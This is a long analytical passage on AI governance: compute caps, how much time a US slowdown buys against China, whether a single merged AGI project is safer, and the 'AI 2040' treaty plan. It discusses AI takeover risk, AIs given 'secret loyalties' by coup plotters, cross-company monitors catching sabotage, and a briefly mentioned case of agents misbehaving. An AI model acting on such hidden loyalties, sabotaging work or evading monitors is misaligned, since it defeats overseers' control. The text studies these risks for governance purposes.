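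Both a cap and a waiting period require someone to check what a company's computers are doing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs these checks because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on machines that nobody monitors. In the full version of the cap proposal (Dean and Larsen 2026), the company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals.

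Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, and its research would go about 18% faster than it would at 15%, which seems tolerable. Deciding what counts as capabilities research may be harder, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

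In August the AI Futures Project had suggested stronger rules for all American companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, start with a temporary pause and then offer alternatives. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the long run, they prefer that outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month.

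A company that stayed just under that monthly ceiling for a year would run a total risk of 11%. If three companies did so independently, the total would be 30%. The safety of a slowdown therefore depends on how low the monthly limit is, and when several companies are developing AGI, a single limit needs to cover the whole industry's combined risk.

Safety research can also get more resources without a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety from capabilities research with taking it from customers, which leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline case, taking it from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. Extra safety work without a delay could therefore be better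 than a short delay alone. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from a slowdown of many years, which the paper doesn't test because Gan's regulator faces a deadline for every capability.

### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a law binds every American company and China is six months behind. If the American companies stop and China continues at its usual speed, China catches up in six months. If they slow to half speed, China takes a year to catch up, but the world still gains only six months, because the American companies make six months' worth of progress during that year.

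Slowing down gains more if it also slows China. Lifland and colleagues expect this because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American advances to steal. Say that 40% of China's progress comes from copying, and that this part slows in step with the American companies:

| American companies | China's progress | Months until China draws level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
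| Stop | All its own | 6 | 6 months |
| Half speed | All its own | 12 | 6 months |
| Stop | 40% copied | 10 | 10 months |
| Half speed | 40% copied | 20 | 10 months |
| Half speed, after theft cuts the lead to 1 month | All its own | 2 | 1 month |

The rows with copying are optimistic, since a follower can keep copying what the leader has already released. The last row shows why Anthropic wanted to secure its weights before training a stronger model. A government would also want to hold part of the lead in reserve, in case it had misjudged China's progress. If it held back two months of a six-month lead, it would have four months left for a slowdown.

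When a country uses its lead to slow down also matters. An early slowdown gives companies time to improve security before they have more dangerous models to protect. A later one would let researchers study models much more like the ones they fear, but by then rivals might have eliminated the lead through espionage.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought article, argues that the American lead of a few months doesn't limit how much time a slowdown could buy. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when their capabilities are equal. If so, American companies could slow to China's speed without ever falling behind, and progress that would have taken them one year would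 take nearly two. The time gained would keep growing for as long as they held that pace, well beyond the original six-month lead.

This is the strongest argument for an American slowdown without a treaty, but it depends on stopping theft and distillation, which have let Chinese companies move faster than their own computers would allow. Parrack agrees that the lead is "functionally illusory" if another state can take it overnight. Another problem is that America's ninefold advantage is divided among several projects, so no single one has it. If four equal Chinese labs pooled their computers, they would have slightly more computing power than the leading American lab.

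Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might slow progress only a little overall. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that avoided such accidents could make up some of the time it spent on precautions. That is believable for small precautions, but a slowdown gains time only if it delays progress.

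### If every project took part

If an agreement covered every project in the world, no outsider could overtake the group, and the delay could last as long as governments were willing and able to enforce it. The main threat would then be hidden projects, which might be slow. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a secret project with 1% of a frontier company's research computers would need ten years to do what the company could do in one. It would move faster if it used a strong stolen model to do its research, so protecting model weights would matter under a treaty too.

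Governments could also slow the growth of computing power itself. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues gives some idea of the effect, although it models a company's spending plans rather than a treaty. It uses OpenAI's projections, in which spending on computing grows more slowly from about 2028, to estimate when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month. AI would succeed at half of these tasks in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slower growth. The slower growth would delay success at 80% of them by seven years.

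A slowdown delays harder milestones by longer because they require more progress at the slower pace. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and halving the growth of computing power stretches this to 14 months. A milestone four doublings away would then come 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would come 56 months late. Accounting for human researchers' contribution hardly changes this, since halving the growth of computing power would then slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

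These are the longest delays in any of the forecasts, but the model behind them assumes that software progress alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. That assumption has become harder to defend now that AI does a good deal of the research. If it is wrong, slowing growth in the number of chips would buy less time, and governments would need to restrict what companies do with the chips they already have.

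### A year or two, many years, or a full stop

Whether four months is a lot depends on how much time is left and how much the work requires. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who long expected a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that view, a four-month delay would lengthen the time available by between a third and two-thirds, which would be very welcome but quite possibly not enough.

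Amodei is more hopeful about what a modest delay could do. In his September essay he argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. In November he still opposed stopping, because he thought that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that it was possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

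The AI Futures Project doesn't think a year or two is enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would probably take "many years of slowdown", because researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the project thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would go as slowly as they could without losing. Larsen and Dean call the year gained from their own cap "most likely insufficient" and would use it to set up something more durable, such as the project's AI 2040 plan.

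Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and measurements of delay can't settle that. Amodei has evidence that extra alignment work improves current models. But a method that works on a model people can still correct may fail on one they can't, and two years might not be long enough to find out. If Lifland is right about the difficulty, the delay needed is several times longer than most measures American companies could take alone would provide.

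Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he read Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day wait he revised that to 85 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop the car, and that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

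The metaphor has only one car, so it leaves out competition between companies. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley explained why a company might rationally refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, unless its example persuaded others to stop too.

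Häggström's side of the argument, whose slogan is "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", relies on rivals following a lone stop. On Dearnaley's numbers, and assuming all would be well if everyone stopped, a lone stop is the better choice if it has at least a 50% chance of bringing every rival to a halt. A single rival would therefore have to be at least 50% likely to follow, while five rivals who decide independently would each have to be at least 87% likely to.

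## Would one project be safer than several?

A company that stops alone has to hope that its rivals will follow. If there were only one project, its managers could stop whenever they liked and nobody would overtake them. This is the simplest reason for merging the projects, and people have proposed doing it within one country, across an alliance and across the whole world. The main objection is that whoever ran the only project would have no competitor to expose their mistakes or resist them.

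### Proposals for a joint project

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that developers who collaborated would be in less of a hurry, could spend more on safety and could share ideas about controlling AI. He thought collaboration would also give states less reason to fight over the technology and spread its benefits to more people. But he was wary of setting up a large formal collaboration early, because it might speed up AI development. He suggested starting with a shared norm that superintelligence should be for the common good.

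A later, more detailed proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), lists the units a single project would need. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, separately from the people managing the risks. A geopolitics division would track foreign rivals and plan for emergencies, including stolen weights, military threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power. These precautions are sensible, but everyone responsible for them would work for the organisation they were meant to check.

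A national project would also be hard to start both quickly and safely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that one built from today's components could have Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centres. Factories in Taiwan do most AI chip manufacturing and packaging, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

The usual model for an international project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a joint frontier project for "bridge powers", countries that might otherwise come to depend on the United States or China. It puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. But CERN's members pool their money for physics that few of them could afford alone, whereas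 European governments backed Airbus to compete with American manufacturers. An AI project like Airbus would be one more competitor, and in the economists' race model a new competitor helps only while it stays cautious.

### Racing at home and abroad

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how combining the Western projects, or closing all but the leader, would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They mostly equate Western projects with American ones.

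A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, which is consistent with the economists' results on consolidation. The reduction might be modest, since teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could reduce racing between separate projects. A merger would also end any competition between companies to be the safest and remove their incentive to scrutinise each other's systems.

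The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. Suppose three equal American companies are six months ahead of three equal Chinese ones, and all six progress at the same rate and share nothing. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, merging three companies makes research 1.7 times as fast.

| Who merges | American lead a year later |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 6 months |
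| Only the United States | 15 months |
| Both | 3.5 months |
| Only China | None, and China is 3 months ahead |

If both countries merge their projects, both move faster. The United States keeps the same lead in discoveries, but China now needs only 3.5 months to make them, so the lead is shorter in time. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond to an American merger by speeding up, so merging might well not lengthen the American lead.

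The merged project might also progress more slowly than its computing power would allow. It would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Fusion research is a disputed precedent for centralization slowing progress. For decades, one type of reactor, the tokamak, received most of the public money, and some people think this crowded out better designs. Others think fusion had to wait for better magnets whoever was in charge.

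Even a long lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. A government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause the project while it was winning.

### Security and the weakest project

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with and access to the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Some weak points, such as the number of employees who could leak something, depend on total size. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the model weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them. They expect a merger to help more against less capable thieves.

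Their critics reply that a thief needs to succeed only once, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose China has a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single merged project. If it divides its effort among three equally advanced projects and has a 30% chance with each, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one model. To be as secure as the merged project, each of the three would have to keep China's chance of stealing its model below 21%.

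Hadshar and Davidson answer that the US government would be able and willing to provide strong security for several projects, or to require it. They admit that they are not experts, and they list security first among the ways they could be wrong. Two years later, Anthropic was delaying a model partly to protect its weights better, so the government had evidently not solved the company's security problem.

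### Draws from an urn

Another argument for merging is that, even if nobody raced, each additional project would be another chance to build an unsafe AGI. If one unsafe AGI is enough for a disaster, five independent projects that each have a 90% chance of building a safe one have only a 59% chance of avoiding disaster. A safe AGI built three months before somebody else's unsafe one may not help much, because harming people is often easier than protecting them. Assassins, for instance, have killed four US presidents. People who make this argument want a single project to build one AGI, inspect it carefully, and, if it is safe, use it to improve the odds that the next one is safe before building another.

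Davidson replied that one good project might make the rest safe. It could discover how to align advanced AI and share the method, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power. It could also show that a careful company can make money, which would leave the others without an excuse for carelessness. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it.

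Suppose each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of finding a solution. At least one will find it 92% of the time, but all five will do so only 1% of the time. If a single unsafe AGI is fatal, a solution found by only some of the projects has to reach the others before they build AGI. Five projects are then safer than one only if the solution spreads in time in more than about 43% of those cases. Critics doubt that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson pointed out that a company could also profit by proving its AI was aligned, though very few people might be able to check the proof.

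He thought that the good project would matter more in late 2024 and for a few years afterwards. He accepted that the bad project may matter more once AI can design weapons that could end the world. This is a substantial concession, because the case for merging is mostly about that later period.

But the urn argument supports a single project less clearly than it seems to, because every new model is a draw and a single project trains many models. If twenty models each carry a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk is 33%, whether one project trains all twenty or five projects train four each. A merger therefore helps only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models or makes each one safer, and an agreement among separate projects might do the same.

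### Who could stop the only project?

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Without rivals, it would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, which companies now do partly to avoid losing customers to rivals. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can work more closely with one project than with six.

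All this would help anyone planning a coup. The plotters might have sole use of the strongest AI, or give it "secret loyalties", so that it served them while appearing to serve everyone. Independent developers would be among the people most likely to notice.

Good rules could reduce the danger. For example, the project might do only the pretraining and safety testing, and let many private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a project that became very powerful could ignore these rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

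Having several projects also lets people check one company's AI against another's. If the two disagree about whether a program is safe, people know to inspect it more closely, whereas two copies of the same AI will probably miss the same flaw. If each of two monitors misses 10% of sabotage and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. The benefit shrinks the more similarly the companies train their models.

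Opponents of a single project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and which wise characters refuse to take. The comparison suggests that taking such power is wrong even if the new ruler means well, just as slavery is wrong even under a kind master. People behave decently partly because they depend on each other, and the Ring's owner wouldn't depend on anybody. An organisation that expected to gain this much power would also attract people who wanted it. Three rings with separate owners would be better than one, though the owners could still conspire. By design, the comparison omits the reasons for forging a ring, such as the belief that somebody worse is about to forge one.

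Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and are more confident that nobody should be very sure merging would be good. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 9% should oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only three points, while someone who puts it at 30% should support the merger, because the reduction would be ten points.

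### One dominant AI or many

Even with several projects, one AI could become dominant if its project gets far enough ahead. Developers would then have only one chance to align it, and the future would depend almost entirely on its goals.

If many AIs of similar strength coexist, one bad AI needn't be catastrophic. Human societies contain many criminals, and survive because most other people resist them. Other AIs might resist a bad one in the same way, provided defence is about as easy as attack. Developers could also learn from their failures. Researchers in 2015 would have had little idea how to align GPT-4 on the first attempt, but a few years of practice on weaker models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

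Weaker AIs might also unite against a leader. In strategy games about building empires, the largest empire tends to grow fastest, but human players usually anticipate this and form an alliance against it. The alliance works only while the leader is weaker than the rest combined.

Measures that prevent a bad AI from taking over would also prevent a good one from removing its dangerous rivals. The more successful these measures are, the more likely it is that many AIs will have to coexist for a long time.

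Competition among many AIs could be bad for people, because it may favour AIs that care less about them. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on people and grows by 90% a year. If they start with equal resources, the first will have 2.8 times as much as the second after 20 years, and 13 times as much after 50. This counts against Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's tentative preference for a world in which many AIs survive.

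The same thing could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how. In one of its stories, companies adopt software that advises their managers and later replaces them. The most automated companies make decisions and deals fastest, so the others have to automate too. The automated companies increasingly trade materials, construction and machinery with each other, until they need nothing from companies that still depend on people. Critch calls this network a "production web".

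Each AI in the web does what its company built it to do, which is to produce more. But the web as a whole gradually uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people are sure of the danger, they rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. Closing one company earlier wouldn't have helped much, because a competitor would have taken its place.

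In Bostrom's terms, the developers in this story have solved the control problem but not the political one. A single project wouldn't necessarily prevent this outcome, because thousands of companies could build a production web out of copies of the same AI. Rules for how all companies use AI would address it more directly, if governments adopted them while they could still enforce them.

### Many projects with one timetable

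The number of AGI projects and the number of parties deciding the pace can vary separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. For example, a single American project could race China at full speed, while a dozen companies could all follow one timetable set by a treaty. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar distinction in its scenarios for advanced AI, which it places on two axes: the speed of progress and how concentrated development is.

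Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson would also call such a treaty centralisation, because a single process would determine who may train which models. Hadshar and Davidson use the word only for cases where one project does all the pretraining. Their definition is more useful here because a company that needs permission to train a stronger model can still expose its rivals' misconduct and compete with them for customers.

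*AI 2040*, also called "Plan A", is the most detailed plan for having many projects advance at the same pace. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

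Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, explained its four principles in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise:

- Buy time by banning runaway intelligence explosions, while still allowing steady progress.
- Make AI research completely public, apart from the model weights. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly. Slower progress and open research should let others catch up with the leaders.
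- Keep the deal reversible. If it collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power.

The plan would therefore increase the number of projects at the frontier, but they would all follow one timetable instead of separate ones. Each government, rather than a global regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the other governments could check what those companies were doing.

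### How the deal would work

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes how the two governments could make a deal without trusting each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips by tracing sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres.

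The chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect, with monitoring equipment that should take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and would then add up to about 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell AI, up to a limit on its abilities. Both countries would raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts. They would then stop raising it and use millions or even billions of these AIs to work on alignment and much else. Guards would keep the AIs inside secure data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. A single project would lack this diversity of AIs. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue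 past 2040.

Astral Codex Ten argues against going more slowly from the start because arms control agreements don't last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fell apart within a few years. Better chips would also make hidden projects easier over time, and China or the United States might have hidden the missing 1.5% of its chips. The planners calculate that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But they disagreed among themselves, and *Additional research for Plan A* still describes their uncertainty as substantial.

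The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Objections to AI 2040

The plan includes little about how governments would settle disagreements. In its story, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese ones don't, so the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. Neither government will want to give its main rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing what has to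 happen before anyone can use that power. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had left this part loose on purpose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even bargaining with full information would be better than the current situation. That may be true, but persuading two governments to sign would still be difficult.

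The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. The plan assumes that China fears falling behind, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and may expect to catch up in AI. The author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. At least one of the two countries may therefore always be willing, but both would have to agree.

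Privacy is a more serious problem. If most work runs on AI and nearly all AI runs in monitored data centres, governments could read almost anything. The plan promises some users that nobody will store their conversations, but at its proposed limits the strictest guarantee would cover only about one chip in a million. The author who replied would accept much wider privacy protection, and thought the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. A commenter answered that governments and companies able to enforce the plan would always gain by dropping the parts that protect everyone else. This is the One Ring problem again, with the power held by a small group. Having many projects does little to protect the public if the people who agree on their pace also agree to exclude the public.

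Open research could undermine the delay. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one person feared that somebody would publish a way to build superintelligence on modest computers, which inspectors could never find. Others thought this unlikely because most advances in algorithms depend on large-scale computing. Another commenter imagined a small American agency judging whether an Indian company's new training data was dangerous while also handling complaints about bias and an ocean data centre's effect on fish. He thought regulators could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress, and preferred dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret stock of chips would then be far more valuable to whoever had it.

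The long pause is also hard to believe in. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that the world couldn't have millions of AIs as good as top human experts for years without producing superintelligence, and expected superintelligence within a few years of starting the plan. The planners rely on inspections and secure data centres to prevent this. The pause would severely test both, because the AIs would be working on alignment, and some of what they learned would probably also help someone build a stronger AI.

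The plan also assumes that governments would leave AI in private hands. Another commenter pointed out that a president who believed in superintelligence, and whose voters disliked AI companies, might take the companies over. The United States would then have a single national project, with the dangers of concentrated power that the plan tries to avoid.

In the story, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. He thinks it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. China would then decide whether to match rules that American companies already had to follow, and those companies would still be separate.
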